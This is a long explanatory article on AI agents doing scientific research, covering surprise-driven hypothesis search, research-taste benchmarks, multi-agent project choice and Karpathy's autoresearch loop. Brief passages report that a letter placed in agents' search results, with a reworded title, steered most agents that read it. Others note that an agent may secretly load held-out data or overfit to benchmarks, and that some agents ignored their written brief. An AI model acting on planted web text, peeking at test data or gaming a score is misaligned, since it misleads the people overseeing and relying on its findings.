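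Suppose it does this *n* times at each stage, and the model answers "true" *k*₀ times before seeing the results and *k*₁ times after. If *θ* is the probability that the data support the hypothesis, the model's beliefs about *θ* are

before: Beta(1 + *k*₀, 1 + *n* − *k*₀)

after: Beta(1 + *k*₀ + *k*₁, 1 + (*n* − *k*₀) + (*n* − *k*₁)).

A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and Beta(*a*, *b*) has its mean at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

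BS = ∫ *p*_after(*θ*) ln [*p*_after(*θ*) / *p*_before(*θ*)] d*θ*.

The result counts as a surprise only if the mean also crosses 0.5, so that the model goes from leaning one way to leaning the other.

In the retailer's data, the hypothesis might be that customers who use a discount code on their first order are more likely to return. If the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the analysis, its belief is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78. The analysis finds no such pattern, and the model now answers "true" only 3 times out of 30. Its new belief is Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45. The divergence is about 7.6 and the mean has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as a surprise. If the model had answered "true" all 30 times after seeing the results, the mean would have risen to 0.89 without crossing 0.5, and the result would not have counted as a surprise.

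The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results above it. To choose which branch to extend, it gives each one the score

(surprises / tests in the branch) + *C* √(2 ln *N* / tests in the branch),

where *N* is the number of tests under the parent and *C* sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Suppose the system has run ten tests on delivery, with four surprises, and two on pricing, with none. With *C* = 1, delivery scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and pricing scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next test is about pricing. If pricing continues to produce nothing, its score will fall and the search will return to delivery.

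With GPT-4o on 21 datasets, this search found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than simpler searches did on the same budget. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the search did no better than one that always extended the most promising branch. In February 2026, the researchers replaced the divergence with the change in the mean, which is 0.33 in the discount example, and began giving partial credit for smaller shifts.

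### Surprising to the model, useful to a scientist

A result that surprises GPT-4o may already be known to a specialist, so Agarwal and colleagues asked people to rate the hypotheses. The findings surprised these raters 67 per cent of the time. When the search instead pursued results the model labelled "surprising", the figure was 11 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for "interesting" and 21 per cent for "useful". Measuring a change in the model's belief evidently worked much better than asking the model to judge results directly.

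The paper overstates the raters' expertise by calling them domain experts. They had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject and were recruited through an online survey platform, but some said they knew little about the dataset's field. They typically spent 20 minutes rating 20 hypotheses.

Their ratings of usefulness are more of a problem for the method. Hypotheses from the surprise search averaged 0.79 out of 1, and those from the other three averaged between 0.78 and 0.80. Ratings of interest were also nearly the same. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people don't judge usefulness or interest consistently. That may be right, especially as raters seem to have called almost everything useful. But the study gives no evidence that searching for surprise finds more useful results, which is what a scientist or a retailer would want.

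Surprise can also come from a mistake, since a bug or a mislabelled column can overturn a well-founded belief as easily as a discovery can. Members of the team checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that the code followed the plan in 98 per cent of them, so bugs may be rare. Small samples are a less obvious cause. The surprises more often came from data failing to support a belief than from the reverse, and a small dataset can fail to support a belief that is true. One of the paper's sample analyses looks for an interaction between two factors in only 80 brain donors, too few to detect anything but a strong one.

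Scientists who worked with AutoDiscovery had a similar complaint at an Ai2 event in August 2026. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that the system produced statistically surprising hypotheses that made little biological or clinical sense, and that the system became much more useful once cancer researchers contributed what they knew. Ai2 gives no figures, but it has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own system. Bodhisattwa Majumder, one of the system's developers, said that current systems can't reliably tell an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible or already understood.

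Hoifung Poon, of the biotechnology company Recursion, said this kind of work is hard to delegate because the results can be hard to check. Delegating a records search or a summary of papers saves time, and people know how to check the result. An unexpected mechanism may be more valuable, but finding out whether it is real can take further analysis and replication. Kelly Paulson, a cancer researcher, likewise said that research, unlike search, requires both discovery and verification.

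### Covering the ground first

In *Nomad*, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) start from a different weakness, which is that a language model tends to return to the same obvious topics when it chooses for itself. They asked OpenAI's o3-deep-research to find insights in a collection of United Nations and World Health Organization reports. The six titles they give as examples are all about converging or interconnected crises, and four contain the word "polycrisis".

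The Nomad system first builds an "exploration map". A model extracts topics from the documents and groups them into a tree, with broad subjects at the top and narrower ones below. For each investigation, Nomad starts at the top and moves to the least-explored topic at every level until it reaches the end of a branch. It then proposes several hypotheses, grades them for impact, relevance and difference from earlier ones, and picks the best. One agent investigates the hypothesis by searching documents, databases or the web. A second agent checks the finding against the same sources and sends it back with comments if the support is weak. Only findings that pass this check become reports.

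In the retailer's database, AutoDiscovery would return to deliveries as long as they kept producing surprises. Nomad would look at pricing, stock, staffing and advertising before going back to deliveries, even if the first delivery result was remarkable.

Nomad was tested on the UN and WHO reports and on 50 papers about AI agents. Over repeated runs, its reports were more varied than those of rival systems, with titles such as "Malaria's Disability Data Gap" and "Cyclones, Surveillance, and Hunger". They also scored higher for overall quality and for how easily a reader could act on them, and their numbers were well supported by the sources. Greater variety would be expected from a system that always moves to the least-explored topic, so this result confirms that the map works as designed but doesn't show that the extra topics matter. The second agent can reject unsupported claims, but a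 well-supported claim can still be one that people at the WHO already know.

### Hundreds of tests on one dataset

An agent that tests enough hypotheses will find some patterns that are due only to chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. Suppose that 100 of them are true and the tests detect 80 of those. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 95 of the 1,900 false ones will also pass. The system then reports 175 discoveries, and its false discovery rate, the share of them that are false, is 54 per cent.

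Searching for surprising results may increase the share of findings that are due to chance, because most hypotheses the model rates as unlikely will be false if its estimates are reasonably accurate. AutoDiscovery has no step that adjusts for the number of hypotheses it has tried or retests findings on new data, although individual analyses may include their own corrections.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest version divides 5 per cent by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025 per cent and would miss many real effects. A method called LORD is better suited to an agent that doesn't know in advance how many tests it will run. It sets the threshold for each new test according to when earlier discoveries came, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. This limit holds only if the system counts every test. If an agent tries four versions of an analysis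 and records only the best, three tests go uncounted. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* therefore puts the record-keeping in the surrounding software, so that no test can run without updating the record.

The other remedy is held-out data. The agent explores one part of the records, and someone tests its shortlist on a part it has never seen. If the second round of tests is as sensitive as the first, about 64 of the 80 true discoveries would pass again, but only about 5 of the 95 false ones. The false discovery rate falls from 54 to 7 per cent. The agent must not see the held-out records before this test, which is harder to ensure when it writes its own code and may load the whole file without anyone noticing. Reusing the held-out records also weakens the protection. If the agent sees which findings failed, revises them and tries again on the same records,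 those records have become part of the exploration. The same problem arises when agents repeatedly tune themselves against one benchmark.

Neither remedy helps with a fault that affects all the data. If the retailer's new checkout page stopped linking orders to accounts, the apparent fall in repeat purchases will show up as clearly in the held-out half as in the first, and it will pass any threshold. The agent would need a separate source, such as the payment company's records, to discover that customers were still coming back.

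## Judging which research directions are worth pursuing

Fresh data can show that a pattern in the retailer's records is real, but not that it was worth studying. Research judgment, often called research taste, is the ability to tell which problems, experiments and results deserve further work. Choosing a problem, such as repeat purchases or empty shelves, commits weeks or months of work, and it can take years to find out whether the choice was good. Choosing the next experiment commits only hours or days, and the result usually shows soon whether it helped. TastyBench, a small benchmark from 2025, calls the choice of problem strategic taste and the choice of experiment tactical taste.

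TastyBench asked models to compare the ideas behind 38 papers on reinforcement learning and predict which would gain citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. But citations are a questionable standard, since they also depend on who wrote a paper and how fashionable its subject was. One test from 2026 relies on hindsight instead, and another from the same year relies on expert opinion.

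### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test of tactical judgment. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. Several Claude models were shown the session up to each of these moments and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's actual step. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

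Anthropic picked moments at which the researchers had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a sound next step 70 per cent of the time. If we look only at the moments when the researcher's step was poor, the model will still pick a sound one 70 per cent of the time, and will appear to be much better than the researcher. Anthropic acknowledges that the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison".

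Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's move was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If *p* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are strong, and the rest resemble the 129 detours, the model's overall rate of winning would be

0.64(1 − *p*) + 0.20*p*.

This is above 50 per cent only if fewer than about a third of the researcher's decisions are strong. Anthropic's researchers presumably choose well more often than that, but the calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic doesn't report *p* and gives the 20 per cent for its models in general rather than for Mythos Preview.

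The test is better evidence of change between models, since they all faced the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the rise from 51 to 64 is probably real but its size is uncertain. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge was comparing untested plans with steps whose outcomes it knew. This favoured the models at the detours, where the researcher's step had failed, and the researcher at the strong moments, where it had worked.

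Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes other tests of the model by METR and Epoch AI, two organisations that evaluate AI systems. On an unpublished machine-learning task, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But the testers found that Mythos Preview was poor at judging the quality of ideas and drew overconfident conclusions.

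### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton came closer to testing how models choose a project by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Claude had derived many of the questions from real proposals by human researchers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored Claude's proposals from 1 to 5.

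Four researchers read the proposals for each question individually, then formed two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

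| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues say that discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53 to 68 per cent. Most of the rise seems to have come from the filter, because discussion alone left overall agreement slightly lower. Even the rise among confident researchers could be chance, because it rests on about 70 comparisons at each stage. Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 23 per cent of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal.

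For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Researchers who had not taken part in the relevant discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares one person's score for the first with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

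Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice on 60 per cent of the pairs. Every other model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored too close to 50 per cent to rule out guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. Fable 5 therefore probably falls short of the researchers, but the test is too imprecise to measure the gap or rank the other models.

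Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, compared with 60 per cent overall. If both figures come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, although their instructions warned against this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. So part of the gap comes from the models' tendency to favour whatever fits the request. That tendency is useful in an assistant, but it would make the models worse at deciding whether the retailer should be asking about repeat purchases at all.

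Extra reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest, but the other models showed no consistent gain.

No TASTE results seem to be available for models released since, but Anthropic has published broader assessments. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" at AI research and development. In November, teams used Mythos 5.2 in an exercise on biological threats. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the model's judgment had improved much more slowly than its usefulness. Anthropic's report, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model overestimated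 how new a minor variation on existing work was, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered.

### What agreement with experts measures

TASTE uses expert opinion as its standard because nobody has carried out the proposals. A model with better judgment than the experts would therefore lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The filters also remove most of the contested proposals, though a research director may need judgment most when colleagues disagree. A high score would show that a model could stand in for an experienced colleague on fairly clear cases, but not that it could spot an important idea most experts had dismissed.

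The comparison with people is also uneven. The labels came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas each model answered alone. But the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, which is little time to assess a plan for several months' work.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected expert opinion on a much larger scale. They extracted the scientific puzzle from recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses based on their own papers. After discarding careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, mostly in biology and medicine.

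In these ratings, how probable a hypothesis seemed influenced scientists' willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as how novel it seemed. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing than their junior colleagues to pursue the AI-generated hypotheses, even when both groups rated them equally highly. All the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, so some of this reluctance may be about the source. Caution is often sensible when a failed experiment is expensive, but a model trained to imitate these experts would also learn to favour familiar ideas.

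### Weak ideas that models don't reject

Models seldom proposed that an expected effect was absent. For the retailer, such a hypothesis would be that slow deliveries had no effect on repeat purchases. Human authors made this kind of hypothesis central in only 0.8 per cent of papers, but every model did so much less often. In about nine-tenths of the cases where the author had proposed no effect, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suspect that one cause is that positive results greatly outnumber negative ones in the published literature.

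The models also judged hypotheses more leniently than scientists did. Bao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research the same scoring guide as the scientists. The models placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, whereas the scientists marked weak ones harshly. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely widened the range. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini). A system in which one model proposes ideas and another selects them could therefore let through many that a scientist would reject.

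Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small model, on the scientists' preferences. It learned to give each hypothesis a score *s*, so that the chance of a scientist preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Two hypotheses with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being the one a scientist rates higher, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make these chances fit scientists' actual choices. On pairs it hadn't seen, the version for biology correctly predicted which hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69 per cent of the time for novelty, 67 per cent for probability and 62 per cent for feasibility. Across all fields, the scores from o4-mini Deep Research predicted this correctly 43, 55 and 41 per cent of the time.

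That difference is partly due to format. Lenient judges often give two hypotheses nearly the same score, and general models reached 53 to 61 per cent when Bao and colleagues asked them to compare a pair directly. The judges were also 2025 models, although TASTE suggests many newer ones still have trouble with similar comparisons.

Bao and colleagues also report that their trained model agreed with scientists more often than human reviewers agreed with each other, which was 61 per cent of the time across submissions to 46 conferences. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers were judging other people's whole papers and the scientists were judging short hypotheses about their own work. Still, a small model evidently learned some of what experts prefer from a few thousand scientists' ratings, and general models hadn't learned this from their ordinary training.

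### When many agents choose at once

Even a good project is a poor choice if a hundred other agents have already chosen it. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each chose their own AI safety project. Their choices overlapped about as much as if each agent had picked at random from 60 equally likely projects. Any two agents would then have a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same project, so 120 agents would produce about 119 matching pairs on average.

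Averroes Labs proposes that agents choose their projects by weighted random draw. The agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each. It then weights the options by how promising the examples are and runs a line of code that draws one in proportion to the weights. It repeats the process within the chosen option until it has a single question that a first experiment could test. If an agent gives one area a weight of 0.3 and a project within it 0.2, it has a 6 per cent chance of choosing that project. When the agents used this method, their choices were as spread out as if they had about 890 projects to choose from, which would mean about eight pairs of matching choices.

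The random draw made the difference. Agents that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help. The draw also has to come from outside the model. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* (2026), 40 copies of one Claude model all answered 37 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. When told to pick a number that few others would, 18 of the 40 chose 60, because they had all derived it from the same session identifier. When each copy had a private source of randomness, their answers spread out about as well as dice rolls.

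The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project the agent thinks is worse, and Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much this lowers quality. The draw is worthwhile if a duplicate project adds little, as when two agents run the same experiment on the same model. It is less attractive if the top project is far better than the rest or needs several independent attempts. The advice applies only to agents that are free to choose their project, and Fantl tells agents to follow a specific direction if someone has given them one.

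Getting agents to use the method was a separate problem. Fantl describes tests with about 5,300 agents in which a letter explaining the method appeared among their search results. Changing only the letter's title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed it from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. OpenAI agents reviewing the literature never opened the letter in 221 attempts. The letter was meant to help, but the experiment also shows that a stranger's web page can influence which project an agent takes up.

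Spreading agents across a field doesn't make their ideas original. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research area, closer to the literature the agents had started from, and less like the research that people went on to do. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as those of human authors, but they gave each model a specific puzzle from a paper, so a person had already chosen the problem.

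People also chose the topics in a study where 936 agents worked for twelve weeks across 35 laboratories. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents shared a preprint server, reviewed one another's work and often corrected their own claims. They reliably found mistakes when they could run the code, but produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance. Most experiments involved fairly small language models because the results were easy to check by running code. That restriction may have limited the work's originality.

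### Whether research judgment will be automated

Anthropic expects that judgment may be another skill that models lack at first and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. It treats the rise from 51 to 64 per cent on its next-step test as an early sign of this. Anthropic also argues that much progress in AI needs little judgment. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

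When trials are short and a benchmark grades them, an agent can make up for mediocre judgment by trying more things. The best evidence for this comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, who built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a smaller model, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about half an hour and kept improving their scores on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

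However, people had chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks that defined success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an analysis based on two case studies, argues that success on tasks like these is limited evidence about research in general, because the tasks are narrow and their results are easy to verify. An agent can use a benchmark to find out which training method reduces flattery, but not whether flattery was the problem most worth solving.

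Anthropic argues that Claude could speed up research even if models never acquire good taste. People would set the direction, which is a small share of the work, and Claude would do the rest, so each person could steer far more research. If choosing directions takes 5 per cent of the work and agents reduce the other 95 per cent to almost no time, research could go up to 20 times faster, with people making every important choice.

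This calculation includes the time spent making choices but leaves out how much depends on them. A director who spends an hour picking the wrong project may waste a year of everyone else's work, and faster execution doesn't fix that mistake. A wrong choice matters less if a lab has the resources to try every plausible direction. In one of the sceptical responses to Anthropic collected in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". If computing power is scarce, a lab can't try everything, and someone who picks good experiments twice as often needs about half as many to get the same number of successes.

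Training a model to judge which problems are worth studying is also difficult, because feedback on that choice is slow and incomplete. In debugging, the result of a bad step is often clear within minutes, so developers can reward better choices many thousands of times. But if a retailer studies repeat purchases, it may eventually learn whether the study was useful, but not what it would have gained by studying empty shelves instead.

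The model trained by Bao and colleagues shows that expert preferences can provide some of the missing signal. Bao and colleagues doubt this is enough, because scientists keep revising their idea of what makes a good question, and a model trained on current ratings learns only what scientists value now. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can produce the ability to choose problems well.

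Results would be a better signal than opinions, but they are expensive to obtain. The human proposals that inspired those in TASTE were for projects lasting about four months, with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 of computing a month. Running all 50 of the benchmark's proposals at that scale would take at least 200 months of researchers' time and up to $3 million in computing, and someone would still have to judge which results were valuable. Agents that can run such projects cheaply would remove most of the labour cost. As agents get better at carrying out research, they could therefore help produce the data needed to train judgment, at least in fields where they can do the experiments on a computer.

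## Running a long investigation from a written brief

Once someone has chosen a project, an agent can work on it for days without further instructions. All the direction then has to come from the brief, in which a person sets out the goal, the limits and the measure of success before the work starts. In the best-known example, autoresearch, a coding agent works overnight to improve the training of a small language model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released it in March 2026.

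### The autoresearch loop

In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), the person writes the brief, program.md. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model's design, settings and training procedure. Nobody changes prepare.py, which supplies the data and calculates the score.

The agent changes the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

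The score measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads the text in small pieces called tokens. If *p_i* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text is *B* bytes long, then

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p_i*.

A lower score is better. The formula divides by bytes because a score per token would change with token length, even if the model was no better at predicting the text.

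Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 helpful changes, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11 per cent. Karpathy's record on nanochat's *Leaderboard* confirms the speed-up. The leaderboard tracks how long eight processors take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of benchmarks. The agent had experimented on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer model, the training time fell by 10.9 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. He repeated the run five times, and the average score was well above GPT-2's. But he used a private version of autoresearch, which must have differed a little from the public one, because the public version runs 12 experiments an hour and would have completed only 576 in two days.

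### What Karpathy decided in advance

Karpathy chooses the project, the measure of success, the file the agent may change and the length of each experiment before the agent starts. The keep-or-discard rule also defines what counts as good enough. The agent decides only what to try next and how to code it.

About 680 of the 700 experiments led to nothing, but under this arrangement a failed experiment took only minutes and left the code as it was. The fixed time makes comparisons fair, because a larger model that learns more from each example but runs slowly gets no extra time. The single file also keeps the agent's changes small enough for a person to review.

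Agents have become very good at this kind of work. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speed-up.

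Karpathy thinks the loop will work for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". The retailer could use the loop to predict which customers will stop buying, because scoring each attempt against past records takes only minutes. It would be harder to use the loop to find out why repeat purchases fell, because no score measures how close an explanation is to the truth.

The fixed choices also restrict what the loop can find. Commenters on Hacker News objected that a five-minute test favours changes that help early in training and may hurt later. The changes still helped in Karpathy's nearly two-hour runs on the larger model, which partly answers the objection. Another commenter argued that a conventional search would have found most of the changes sooner, since many were adjustments to hyperparameters, ordinary settings such as the learning rate. Karpathy rejected the comparison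 because a language model can rewrite any part of the code and learn from earlier attempts. But he agreed that without more specific instructions, the agent "seems to currently default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning".

He then changed the brief to have the agent look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which programmers compete to train a small model quickly. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new components for the model, some of which helped. The training time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours.

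### Reliable execution, narrow search

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested how agents search when the goal is clear but the choice of method is open. Each agent had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. The score for a selection method π was

*S*(π) = *E*(*T*(*M*, π(*D*))),

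where *D* is the pool, *M* is the untrained model, *T* is the training procedure and *E* is the average result on eight benchmarks. The researchers fixed everything except π. An agent had ten attempts, saw the score after each one, and was graded on its best.

The model scored 28.8 without this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7, achieving 59 per cent of the gain from the whole pool with 1.5 per cent of the data. Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3, Qwen3.5 33.2 and Kimi K2.5 32.8. Three of the best human-designed selection methods scored between 33.2 and 33.6, and the best of ten random selections scored 32.5. The agents chose their methods using the same benchmarks that determined the final score, so some of their gains may be specific to those benchmarks.

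Fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashed through the agents' own fault, but the agents explored little. In the open-ended sessions with Claude Code, only 27 per cent of attempts moved to a new type of method, according to a model judge. In one session, the agent began by balancing the sources of the images and then spent most of its remaining attempts adjusting the proportions, taking 2,500 examples from one source, then 3,000, then 2,000. Kang and colleagues call this difference between reliable execution and limited exploration an "execution-research gap".

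They then tried to widen the search by changing the instructions. The table shows how Claude Code responded.

| Instructions | Attempts using a new type of method | Attempts justified by specific evidence | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and rules only | 27% | 57% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 43% | 51% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional summaries of papers | 38% | 70% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
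| Must cite evidence and predict the effect | 34% | 91% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method | 67% | 100% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Optional advice changed what the agent wrote in its plans more than what it did. Requiring the agent to adapt a published method led to the best result in the study. In that run, the agent favoured examples the model found difficult but left out the most difficult ones, which were probably faulty. The result beat those of human-designed methods that used ten times as much data. The average improved much less, and scores under this requirement ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, so the requirement seems to have made a very good result possible but not reliable.

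Under the same instruction, only 20 per cent of attempts improved on the previous best, compared with 30 per cent under the basic instruction. The winning method came after several failures. A new type of method usually does worse at first, so an agent that aims only to raise its next score has good reason to keep adjusting one that already works.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar limit in a much larger experiment. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, aimed at reaching a target score in as few training steps as possible. Claude Code reached it in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, largely by combining and tuning methods that people had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents' judgment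 may have contributed to this failure, because they sometimes tested a new method without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and so dropped ideas that might have worked.

The agents didn't always follow the written brief either. They were supposed to keep improving on each new record, but they treated the original target of 3,500 steps as the finish until someone repeated the instruction. They were also supposed to continue without the user, but Claude Code stopped to ask for direction so often that it was idle for about 22 hours of its first session. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress.

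### Predictions fixed before each run

A researcher can get a better score without learning why something worked. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a study of four-legged robots learning to navigate in simulation, calls this problem drift. An agent starts with a hypothesis, for example that the robot gets lost because it remembers too little of its route. After a few experiments, the agent has stopped testing the hypothesis and is making small adjustments to whatever raises the navigation score.

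The study's remedy is an experiment card that pairs the agent's prediction with the result, in a fixed format that nobody can edit afterwards. If the agent predicted that more memory would help most on long routes, but it helped equally on all routes, the card shows that the prediction failed. Without the card, the agent could describe the higher score as the result it had expected. The system also stores the user's research preferences in a separate component, the only part allowed to make subjective judgments, while other agents do only mechanical work.

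The system identified a bottleneck that the researchers had overlooked, revived an approach they had abandoned and disproved one of its own hypotheses. A loop that only kept or discarded changes might have missed these useful findings. But the system introduced the cards, the store of preferences and the division of work at the same time, so the findings alone can't show how much the cards contributed.

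Kang and colleagues' results suggest that requiring an agent to commit to predictions can lower its score. One of their instructions required the agent to state its evidence, its hypothesis and the effect it expected before each attempt. The agent's choices became much better grounded, but its average score fell from 33.7 to 32.9. A lower score may be acceptable when the aim is to understand something. An experiment that disproves a hypothesis is useful to a researcher even if it doesn't improve the score, but autoresearch would discard it.

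### What 300 people thought of the loop's output

The score may also be a poor measure of what people want. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, tested this in May 2026. In *When does autoresearch need a human?*, Petrova (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 used Karpathy's loop to improve a small chatbot. The training data were pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. The agent ran 50 experiments of about ten minutes each and scored them by the share of unseen pairs on which the chatbot favoured the answer marked as better.

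Afterwards, a researcher asked the same model to review the 50 experiments and look for gaps. According to Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, the model proposed training a small set of added weights while leaving the original model unchanged, and using only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. It hadn't explored either kind of change in the loop. The researcher suggested neither idea and spent about five minutes on this.

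Prolific then asked 300 people to compare answers from the untrained chatbot, two versions from the loop and two from the conversation. People preferred the loop's versions to the untrained chatbot about 52 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance. They preferred the two versions from the conversation 66 and 60 per cent of the time.

The loop's main version scored slightly worse than no training, while people rated it very slightly better. By both measures, 50 experiments achieved almost nothing. The score was less reliable among the top versions. The highest-scoring version was not the one people liked most overall, although their preference between the top two was too small to be conclusive. Petrova attributes this to the training data. GPT-4 had decided which answer in each pair was better, so beyond a certain point a higher score meant closer agreement with GPT-4 rather than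 with people.

Petrova reports a strong correlation of 0.80 between the two rankings of the four trained versions, but with only four versions, a random ranking would match at least that well one time in six. The comparison between the loop and the conversation also rests on a single run of each, and in the conversation the model had the advantage of 50 finished experiments to learn from. Even so, the model could evidently identify better approaches that it hadn't tried.

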